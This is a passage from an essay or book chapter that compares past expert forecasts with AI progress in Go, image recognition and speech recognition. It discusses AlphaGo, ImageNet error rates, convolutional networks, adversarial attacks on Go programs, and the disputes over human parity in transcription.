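AlphaGo, from Google's London-based AI company DeepMind, learned the missing knowledge through training. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described the program in *Nature* in January 2016. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network, one to suggest moves and the other to judge positions.

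The researchers first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. They showed it about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and adjusted its weights until it guessed the player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the best open-source Go programs of the time. Finally, they trained a value network on positions from millions of games of self-play to predict the winner from the board alone, which programmers had never managed to do with a formula.

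The networks changed the search in two places. In choosing which branch to follow, AlphaGo used a rule of roughly this form:

$$Q_i+c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

Here *Q*ᵢ is the average result so far for move *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the probability that the policy network gave that move. AlphaGo tried moves with a high *P*ᵢ early, but after nine trials a move's bonus was a tenth of what it would have been with no trials. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

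In late 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Less than nineteen years had passed since Hut gave his estimate of a century. "I was way off, clearly", he wrote to the reporter who had interviewed him in 1997, whose second article appeared in the Deccan Herald. Levy conceded after the Fan Hui match, before Lee had played a game. He explained that he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, deciding to work on Go. This explanation overlooks a flaw in his original argument, which assumed that experts must explain their judgement before a machine can have it. Game records, which contain the moves but not the reasons for them, turned out to be enough for a machine to learn from.

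In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and used no human games, beat the earlier AlphaGo 100–0. Its successor AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

### What the sceptics got right

The 1997 sceptics were right that search alone would not be enough and that a champion program would have to recognise patterns, so to that extent the necessity step held for Go, although it had failed for chess. The delay step failed because the forecasters had assumed that people would write the patterns in by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned its own. A stricter necessity claim, that Go requires *human* intuition, also failed, because a machine can match a master's pattern recognition without copying the master's brain.

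Dreyfus, whose 1965 paper a later assessment of AI forecasts rated highly, described Go better than he described chess. He listed its proper method as "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fair summary of how AlphaGo combined a neural network that zeroed in on moves with a search that counted out their consequences. He was wrong about what digital computers could do. He wrote that they lack the necessary tolerance of ambiguity *by definition*, but AlphaGo ran on ordinary digital processors. The same fact counts against a defender who might reply that a neural network is the different sort of computer he was waiting for, since he quoted with approval Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities.

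The reporter had also written in 1997 that a victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 he no longer thought so, even though AlphaGo passed his original test. His change of mind was reasonable, because AlphaGo had shown that a program could play superb Go and do nothing else, which few people had expected when they chose Go as the test.

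### Blind spots and unfamiliar games

Go programs stronger than any human still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program built on similar principles to AlphaGo Zero. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

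In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the trap: training on hand-made examples of it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variants of the same ring. Programs therefore evaluate which stones are alive differently from human experts, and less reliably in positions that ordinary play rarely produces. The 2016 result still stands, since Lee had every opportunity to find a weakness and won one game of five. But while KataGo matches the human function on typical positions, it can fall well short of it in the worst case.

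In 2016 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also objected that AlphaGo could not transfer what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where a person seems to need a few. AlphaZero addressed part of this objection because the same method could learn several games, but it had to learn each one from scratch by playing a vast number of games against itself. An annual competition had already tested programs on games whose rules they had not seen before. In the years before AlphaGo, nearly all the entrants relied on Monte Carlo search because they could not learn enough about a new game quickly.

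The ARC Prize Foundation's harder test of this ability, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions a player uses compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, while the leading general-purpose AI models of that month scored below 1%. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure is a baseline for measuring progress but a poor guide to what the models of December 2026 can do.

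## Recognising what is in a picture, 1966 to 2026

Recognising a cup feels much easier than playing Go, and the first people to program computers to recognise objects expected quick progress. In July 1966 Seymour Papert asked MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set a goal for each month. In July the programs would analyse scenes of plain balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against an even background. In August they would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, then tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a stored vocabulary.

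Papert's 1966 MIT memo set goals for August that were far too hard, though more modest than the plan to solve vision that people often describe. It divided the work among eleven people, who would write programs to find patches of constant colour, trace their outlines and compare the results with hand-written descriptions. A cylinder, for example, had one smooth convex face and another bounded by two parallel lines and two parallel curves. That description works for cylinders, but nobody could write a similar one for a dog. Three years later, Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) was still describing the group's vision research in detail.

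The optimists had assumed that an ability people use without effort must be simple to build, a mistake now associated with Moravec's paradox.

### One object, endless images

By 2007 there was a strong case that visual recognition is difficult. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) wrote in *Untangling invariant object recognition* that about half of a macaque monkey's neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, serves vision. They identified the "invariance problem" as the most basic obstacle: a single object can cast infinitely many images on the retina as its position, size, angle and lighting change, so people effectively never see exactly the same image twice.

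DiCarlo and Cox described the problem geometrically. The eye reports each glimpse to the brain through about a million nerve cells, so the activity of those cells is a point in a space of a million dimensions. If Joe turns his head slightly, the point moves slightly, and all possible views of his face make up a curved surface. Sam's face makes up another. Telling the two apart would be easy if a flat cut separated the surfaces, because a weighted vote of the cells would then be enough:

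$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n>b$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of cell *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is the threshold for answering "Joe". At the retina, no set of weights separates the two surfaces, because they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The information is there, but not in a form that a weighted sum can use. A chain of brain areas gradually untangles the surfaces, though nobody knew how. At the end of the chain, in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a weighted sum of the activity of about 200 cells is enough to identify an object's category.

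Forty-one years after Papert's memo, DiCarlo and Cox wrote that "a robust, real-world machine solution still evades us". They expected one to arrive at nearly the same time as an understanding of the brain's method. This is a mild version of the necessity step, and they gave no date. But they did not want to copy every detail, and they compared studying single IT neurons to studying feathers to understand flight.

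Some of the apparent progress in machine vision was also an illusion. In Caltech101, a popular test at the time, programs had to sort photographs into 102 categories, and the best scored over 60%. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested a deliberately crude model that imitated only the first stage of visual cortex. It had 96 fixed filters for detecting edges and no way to handle changes in position, size or angle. It scored 67%, matching or beating the leading systems.

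They then gave the same model a seemingly much easier task, telling cars from planes in computer-generated images. Its score fell to 50%, no better than chance, as they varied the position, size and angle of the objects. It had done well on Caltech101 because photographers frame their subjects and backgrounds often reveal the category. These results were good evidence for scepticism about machine vision in 2008.

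### The autumn of 2012

In February 2012, *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) described the brain's method as still "little-understood". On 22 October of that year, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later head of AI at Tesla, published a gloomy blog post about a funny photograph of President Barack Obama pressing his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself. *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024) places the scene in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas.

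Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. The scale is only a few white pixels, but the man's pose gives it away. Pressing on a scale raises its reading, the man cannot see the foot behind him, people are sensitive about their weight, and the onlookers are laughing at the confusion he is about to feel. It is funnier because the culprit is the president. (Karpathy himself took the locker room for a hallway.)

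Karpathy argued that understanding a picture takes broad knowledge, and concluded that "we are very, very far" from a machine that could do it, but he gave no date. He doubted an argument he had heard, that a clever learning algorithm with much more data from images, video and "maybe text" would be enough. He thought a computer might also need a body and years of experience in the world.

Karpathy mentioned ImageNet as an example of how narrow the field's tests were. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train programs. A program could name five categories for each test image, and it made an error if the right one was not among them. That autumn, a neural network from the University of Toronto, now usually called AlexNet, won the contest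 with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

All the figures below except the last come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The last comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
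| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

AlexNet showed that the approach Karpathy doubted, a learning algorithm with a lot of data, could suddenly label photographs far better than any earlier method. This did not refute him, because understanding the joke in a photograph is much harder than labelling it.

### How a convolutional network learns features

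AlexNet and the later winners in the table are convolutional networks. To such a network, a black-and-white photograph is a grid of brightness values. The network applies a filter, a small grid of weights, to every patch of the image in turn. For a filter three pixels wide and three high, the response at row *i* and column *j* is

$$h_{i,j}=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{u=1}^{3}\sum_{v=1}^{3}w_{u,v}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

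where the *x* values are brightnesses, the *w* values are the filter's weights and *b* is an adjustable constant. Suppose *b* is zero and the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. The response is then large where a dark area meets a brighter one to its right, and zero on a blank wall. Because the filter uses the same weights everywhere, it finds that kind of edge wherever it occurs.

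Many networks then keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so shifting the object by a pixel or two makes little difference. Each later layer applies its own filters to the responses from the layer before. Finally, the network takes a weighted vote for each category, much like the vote of IT cells.

Researchers start the network with random weights and show it a labelled photograph, and it assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 categories. If it gives the correct one probability *p*, its loss is

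$$L=-\ln p$$

which is 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.1 when *p* is 90%. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Many repetitions with a million photographs turn the random filters into useful ones.

The idea behind the networks of 2012 goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of visual cortex, and Kunihiko Fukushima had built a layered network on the same principle by 1980. The new networks differed mainly in scale. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), Cadieu, Hong and colleagues noted that earlier brain-inspired models had three or four layers, while the new networks typically had seven to nine. Researchers had tuned the earlier models by hand, trained them without labels or used only thousands of labelled images, whereas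 they trained the new ones on millions.

### Better than one person

The human error rate usually cited for ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person, Karpathy, who describes the experience in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. He practised on several hundred images, then labelled 1,500 test images with the help of 13 sample photographs of each category. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images was 6.8%. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0% on 258 images.

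In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first published result below Karpathy's. The textbook gives ResNet the credit for this, but ResNet came later that year. The 4.94% was hardly a win, because a score from 1,500 images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times0.949}{1500}}\approx0.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

The gap between Karpathy and the program was less than a third of that. ResNet's error rate of 3.57% gave it a more convincing lead. The Microsoft team cautioned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

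Because so few people have been tested, the date of parity depends a good deal on which person the machine has to match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a trial in which five people took the test without special practice. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet therefore beat the typical beginner in 2012, but no contest winner beat the best beginner until 2014. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), a year-long comparison with five trained people, found that only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of them. The claim that machines surpassed humans in 2015 therefore rests on Karpathy's score, and any date from 2012 to 2020 is defensible.

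Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. In 37% of his errors, Karpathy confused similar categories, such as ImageNet's more than 120 breeds of dog. Another 24% came from not realising that a category was on the list. None of his errors came from missing small or thin objects, but about a fifth of GoogLeNet's did. GoogLeNet also had trouble with photo filters, sketches, plush toys and unusual viewpoints.

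### Networks and monkey cortex

Cadieu and colleagues tested whether the new networks had solved the invariance problem. They generated 1,960 images of 49 objects in seven categories, including animals, cars and faces. They varied each object's position, size and angle, and placed it against unrelated backgrounds. Two macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in IT cortex. The researchers averaged each site's response over 47 showings.

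They then compared how well simple classifiers could name the category from the monkey recordings and from the networks' internal values. The electrodes had picked up only a small, noisy sample of the activity in IT, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers used only 80 values from each network, to match 80 recording sites, and added noise to match the recordings. The best network, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had trained on ImageNet data, did as well as the IT sample. AlexNet did slightly worse. A model of the first stage of visual cortex, like the one that had done well on Caltech101, stayed near chance.

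The networks had never seen these images, so they had learned to handle variation that the Caltech101 test had largely missed. But the experiment covered only what a monkey takes in at a glance, without eye movements or helpful context, and the 80 recording sites covered a tiny part of the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

It was harder to tell whether the networks and the visual system use similar mechanisms, and Cadieu and colleagues left the question open. Using the networks' values, they could predict how IT sites would respond to new images about as well as they could from recordings in V4, an earlier visual area. No model explained all of the predictable variation. AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network predicted nearly the same sites well (a correlation of 0.96), but the sites that the Zeiler and Fergus network predicted well matched those that V4 did much less closely (0.48).

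Engineers matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex on this task without knowing its wiring or how it develops, so the strong claim that such knowledge is necessary failed. A weaker claim, that a machine needs something like the brain's layered processing, fits the evidence better. That fit may be partly due to researchers having borrowed the layers from biology. Vision transformers, a later type of network, keep the layers but largely replace sliding filters with a design from language processing.

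DiCarlo and Cox's forecast did poorly if success on ImageNet counts as the machine solution, because machines succeeded well before anyone had explained how the brain recognises objects. DiCarlo and Cox could fairly reply that they had asked for a *robust, real-world* solution.

### Where people still see better

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture much more than people do. Given a picture of a cat with elephant skin, people usually answered "cat" and the networks tended to answer "elephant". Texture is a good clue in ordinary photographs, so a network can score well on them without learning to use shape as people do.

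However, some of the evidence that models recognise images poorly is unreliable. Researchers often build harder tests by collecting images that existing models get wrong. If an image has the wrong label, a model that recognises it correctly appears to fail, so the image is likely to end up in the test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, have wrong labels. That estimate depends partly on the judgement of one volunteer, but even half that rate would make many reported failures doubtful.

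The stronger evidence now comes from multimodal models, which handle both images and text. Researchers tested GPT-4o and similar models on standard vision tasks and found that they performed respectably across the range, but well behind the best specialised programs on every task. The multimodal models were noticeably better at identifying things than at judging geometry.

*BabyVision* (January 2026) has 388 questions of 22 types that rely as little as possible on language. Its premise is that children develop basic visual skills well before they can talk. The leading models did much worse than adults, and the researchers concluded that a model can reason well about complicated images without having solid basic vision. Several generations of stronger models have come out since then, so the size of the gap has probably changed. The result is still evidence against judging a model's vision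 by how intelligently it talks about a picture.

### The president's foot

In May 2022, nine and a half years after Karpathy's post, a DeepMind researcher tested the company's new multimodal model, Flamingo, on the Obama photograph. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*, Karpathy called the result "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some of the answers were wrong or imprecise, and the questions had guided the model heavily. Karpathy could not tell whether Flamingo got the joke, but thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

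When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave an example in which the model explained why a picture of a bulky old monitor plug in a phone's charging port is funny. This is arguably better evidence than a correct answer about the Obama photograph would be. That photograph and Karpathy's explanation of it had been online since 2012, so a model might repeat the explanation from the web pages it was trained on.

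Karpathy was right that a machine would need a great deal of knowledge about the world. His doubts about where it could come from were less well founded. He had asked how anyone could begin to collect the data from which a computer would learn how a scale works, but people had already written that knowledge down. DeepMind's *Flamingo* had no body and no direct experience of scales. Azerbayev (2023), in lecture slides on the system, explains that DeepMind joined an image network to an existing language model and trained the connections between them on web pages, captioned images and short videos. The language model accounted for 70 billion of the combined system's 80 billion adjustable values.

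Karpathy's forecast is hard to score because "very, very far" has no deadline. Ten years is a long time in a field that cut its ImageNet error by more than four-fifths between 2012 and 2017, to 2.25% for the winning entry. But a reader in 2012 who took him to mean several decades would have been badly wrong.

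## Recognising speech, 1965 to 2026

In 1952 three engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories described a machine that recognised the spoken digits from zero to nine. Once they had adjusted its circuits to one person's voice, it got 97 to 99% of that person's digits right, but only 50 to 60% of other people's. In *Machine recognition of human language* (1965), Lindgren reported that no machine could yet handle continuous speech and that none was likely to before 1970. Researchers had expected large vocabularies to follow easily once they could break the sound wave into its basic parts. They found that the sound of a word varies between speakers and from one occasion to the next, and that natural speech is far sloppier than words spoken one at a time.

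### Pierce's letter

In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, argued that this difficulty made the whole effort misguided. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended most US government funding for machine translation.

Pierce thought that listeners cannot, in general, identify spoken English sound by sound or even word by word, because the sounds are too indistinct. He thought they instead rely on knowing roughly what the conversation is about and guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) recounts his example of a noisy train, on which a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Both hear the same sound, so the difference must lie in what they know. Pierce concluded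 that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, is "simply impossible" without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language (quoted in Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of a pioneer of the field).

Pierce argued that recognising speech is complex because it takes broad knowledge. His argument is better than most complexity arguments because he had evidence that listeners use this knowledge. He gave no date for general-purpose recognition, and his letter's abstract said only that it "seems far away", according to IEEE's *Speech Recognition*, a set of historical slides. Pierce accepted that machines could recognise small vocabularies with about 95% accuracy, but he saw no economically sound use for such machines.

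Much of the letter was about the researchers. Pierce wrote that their work had been "an experience, not an experiment", and compared them to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted a reply to Pierce in November 1969. He did not answer the charge that glamour and easy money drove the field, because Pierce had offered no arguments for it. He agreed that a program with no understanding can fool some people some of the time. Pierce had also argued that keyboards worked well enough, and compared talking to a computer to steering a car with reins. McCarthy answered that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

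On the main argument McCarthy conceded a good deal. Speakers do often leave out sounds, he agreed, and typing what they said in standard English often takes understanding. But he gave four reasons to carry on:

- Nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone.
- A machine might write down the sounds a speaker actually made, for people to read or other programs to process.
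- When someone is talking to a computer, the program may know as well as a person would which messages make sense.
- Research on meaning was advancing, though even more slowly than research on speech, and engineers could connect the two later.

He denied that most of the researchers were mad inventors, and said they were learning about speech and about how to write programs that cope with very complex circumstances. He admitted that their results were often obscure. A computer could then recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which he did not consider good enough for practical use. But he expected useful results in limited jobs, such as giving commands to a shared computer, after a few years of better programs and a tenfold increase in computing power. He thought the questions that Pierce wanted researchers to ask themselves were reasonable, but that Pierce's motives were not.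 He wrote that Pierce had ended speech recognition work at his own laboratory and was really addressing the people who funded it elsewhere.

According to Furui, the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop the work, which resumed some years later when Itakura, a Japanese researcher, came from the telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the translation report. For about a decade, most American companies and universities stayed out of the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary spoken by a known voice.

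The US Defense Department's research agency was an exception. In 1971 it began a five-year, $15 million programme to recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. According to the IEEE slides, three systems built on hand-written rules scored 24%, 44% and 74%. A fourth, Harpy, matched the sound against stored templates and considered only sentences on a fixed list. It scored 95%, but took 80 times as long to process speech as the speaker took to say it.

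### Counting words

Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group from 1972, found a way to turn the work into experiments. His group tested rival methods on the same recordings and scored them automatically by a fixed rule. The usual score is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the machine replaced with wrong ones (substitutions), *D* the number it left out (deletions), *I* the number it added (insertions) and *N* the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "it is hard to recognise speech" and the machine types "is hard to wreck a nice beach", it has deleted "it", substituted two words and inserted two more. That is five errors in six words, or 83%. The rate can exceed 100% because of insertions. All errors also count equally, so typing "a" for "uh" raises the rate as much as leaving out "not".

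IBM's reason for entering the field was a curious one. As Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for every existing need, and speech recognition promised to use up a lot of computing. His group treated the speaker's words as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given the sound *A*, the machine looks for the string of words *W* that is most probable, which by Bayes' rule is

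$$\hat W=\arg\max_W\;P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor, the acoustic model, estimates how likely those words are to produce that sound. The second, the language model, estimates how likely anyone is to say those words. For example, "serve as the inspiration" is about ten times as common as "serve as the installation". If the sound fits "installation" twice as well, the machine should still choose "inspiration", because the odds favour it by five to one.

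A linguist in the group had promised to write "a little grammar" for the language model, but never did. At a colleague's suggestion the group instead predicted each word from the two before it, by counting how often each sequence of three words occurs in a large body of text. Many perfectly good sequences never occur in the text, and a machine that gave them a probability of zero could never recognise them. The group therefore mixed three frequencies:

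$$P(w_k)\approx\lambda_3 f(w_k\mid w_{k-2},w_{k-1})+\lambda_2 f(w_k\mid w_{k-1})+\lambda_1 f(w_k)$$

where *f* is a frequency in the text and the three weights λ add up to one. If the machine has never seen a sequence of three words, it can fall back on pairs and single words. By 1984 the resulting system, Tangora, could take dictation with a 5,000-word vocabulary in nearly real time, though the speaker had to pause between words and train it on his or her own voice.

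Counting sequences gave the machine a crude version of what Pierce's listener does on the train. It could use what people tend to say without understanding what an inspiration is. Researchers had evidence that this would help even before Pierce wrote. In 1959 Dennis Fry and Peter Denes in London built a recogniser that combined the acoustic evidence with the probability that one sound follows another. Lindgren reported that adding these probabilities hardly improved its recognition of individual sounds but doubled the number of words it got right.

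### Warnings of a dead end

In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences colloquium split over how far this approach could go. Most who spoke thought that the best systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that the systems that eventually matched people would work much like the existing ones. The session's chair disagreed in *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique that called for "a revolution in our thinking". It compared current methods to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions without explaining why they moved. It argued that researchers should make meaning the central problem, and that accurate transcription would then follow. Otherwise, it said, they might be trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, an image borrowed from Dreyfus.

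The critique forecast that human-level speech recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between about 2033 and 2043. It also acknowledged that the majority might be right.

In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) declared that speech recognition had reached a dead end. He wrote that accuracy on conversational speech had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, while people reached as much as 98%, and that more data and computing power no longer helped. He argued that the sound of speech carries too little information, even when combined with statistics from terabytes of text. He cited an estimate of 10^570 possible sentences and said that efforts to give computers grammar and word meanings had also stalled. In his view, speech recognition, once expected to lead to AI, now seemed to require it.

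Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of a speech company, answered in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He wrote that an accuracy figure means nothing without context, and that tuned commercial systems averaged above 90% on their own tasks. Military funding had moved to other speech projects after the attacks of September 2001, so the shift did not show that the field had died. He did not claim that machines were close to matching people in conversation, but he hoped that "some smart kid from a university" would find a better approach.

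The plateau was partly real, in that progress slowed a great deal after 2000 but did not stop. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the best error rates on telephone conversations as 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. The figures are only roughly comparable because the test recordings changed. Fortner was right that more data did little for the methods of the 2000s, but he attributed this to speech itself rather than to the methods. Deep neural networks, which Furui dates from 2010, the year of Fortner's essay, could make much better use of the data.

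Specialists misjudged the timing as well. Around 1990 someone asked Furui how long human-level recognition would take, and he answered "please wait another 20 years". In 2015 he wrote that machines were still far from it, and the first claim that a machine had matched humans at recognising conversational speech came the next year.

### Parity on the telephone

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on two sets of recorded calls from a government test in 2000. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard set, while friends and relatives talk more casually about anything they like in the CallHome set. To measure the human error rate, the researchers had added the recordings to a transcription firm's weekly workload without comment.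 One person typed each recording and a second corrected it.

IBM researchers suspected that this understated how well people transcribe speech. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues hired three transcribers with good records and a fourth to check their work. The table gives the word error rates from both studies, using the rate of IBM's best transcriber as the human rate.

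| Study | People, Switchboard | Machine, Switchboard | People, CallHome | Machine, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 5.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Saon and colleagues | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 10.3% |

By IBM's standard, machines had not quite reached parity on Switchboard, and parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, replied for Microsoft that IBM's transcribers had listened to everything some 12 to 18 times, and that IBM had picked the best of the three after seeing the scores. A larger team, free to discuss hard passages, would do better still, so there is no natural point at which to set the human standard. In August 2017 Microsoft announced that its system had reached 5.1% too. Machines therefore matched ordinary professional work on Switchboard in 2016 and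 careful work in 2017.

For CallHome, Microsoft gave its human transcribers short, separate clips from one side of the call, as it did its machine. IBM's transcribers could apparently hear the whole conversation. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that this may explain much of the gap between Microsoft's human error rate of 11.3% and IBM's 6.8%. If so, Microsoft's transcribers lacked some of the knowledge that Pierce said people rely on. But IBM's transcribers also worked more carefully, and nobody separated the two effects.

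Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine's error rate was higher for the other four, at 7.5% against 5.9%, but so was the transcribers', at 7.7% against 6.0%. These four people were apparently harder to understand, though four is a small sample. The machine and the transcribers also made similar mistakes. At a conference, visitors who saw both transcripts of a sentence picked out the human one in 188 of 353 attempts, hardly better than guessing. The clearest difference was that the machine often confused "uh", used to ask the listener to wait, with "uh-huh", used to encourage the speaker to go on.

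Part of the remaining error came from mistakes in the reference transcripts used for scoring. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct these transcripts and changed some of the scoring rules. A newer IBM research system then had a word error rate of 2.3%, against 4.3% and 4.8% for the two best human transcription services. The linguist had consulted the human transcripts but none of the machine ones, so the corrections should not have favoured the machine. However, IBM's system received the recordings already cut into utterances, which the services did not. Commercial programs that also received uncut recordings scored between 4.5% and 9.7%.

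Machines still did not match people on all kinds of speech. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, called the parity claims "an uncashed check" for many users. He cited error rates of 10 to 14% on YouTube clips and 32 to 59% for people speaking a second language. Microsoft itself had listed noise, distant microphones, accents and rarer languages as unsolved. But error rates like Beaver's do not show how far machines lag behind people, because people also make more errors on difficult recordings. To measure the gap, researchers have to test both on the same audio.

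### People and machines on the same recordings

The best programs now transcribe speech in background noise more accurately than people do. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences under noise that ranged from somewhat louder than the voice to much quieter. The listeners got 85.6% of the words right, while the two best programs, Parakeet and a large version of Whisper, got 95.0% and 94.1%. Two simpler programs, which cannot use the words they have already written to predict the next one, got 58.2% and 70.2%, although they did about as well as people on clean recordings. Pierce would have expected roughly this result, but it isn't a clean test of his idea, because the better programs had also been trained on far more noisy speech. The sentences were also mostly unrelated, so the listeners couldn't use the context of a conversation.

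Whisper also fails in ways a person would not. It sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, or writes text that nobody spoke. The researchers scored these failures as zero because a few of them would otherwise have distorted the average.

Speech is harder to follow when two people talk at once. Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, played two three-minute stories simultaneously to 40 people in India, told them which speaker to follow, and asked multiple-choice questions. They gave several AI models the same task. In the listeners' native Hindi, people answered 91.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 97.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Kannada, the figures were 80.8%, 88.5% and 73.0%. All the other models also did worse than people in both languages. The test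 measured memory as well as hearing, which probably helped the machines. Stronger models have come out since.

The models were also better than people at answering questions about the Hindi speaker, whom both were supposed to ignore. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 82.5% of these questions right, compared with 59.0% for people. The model seems to take in both voices, whereas a person at a party follows one and loses the others.

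In the same study, people scored 81.3% on accented speech from a single speaker of Indian English, and the models scored between 88.8% and 95.3%. But English was the listeners' second language, so the result does not show how the models compare with native speakers of Indian English.

The value of prior knowledge is clearest when speech is severely impaired. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Czech teenager whose speech strangers cannot understand because of a spinal injury and a breathing tube. Standard Whisper recognised none of the words. After training on about 27 hours of the teenager's speech, a small version of Whisper had a character error rate (the equivalent of word error rate for letters) of 56.5% on 25 short test recordings. Four of the teenager's assistants averaged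 70.8%, but the best of them had a lower error rate than the model, at 42.3%. That assistant had helped to assemble the recordings and had a good idea of what the teenager was likely to say.

### Pierce's premise and his advice

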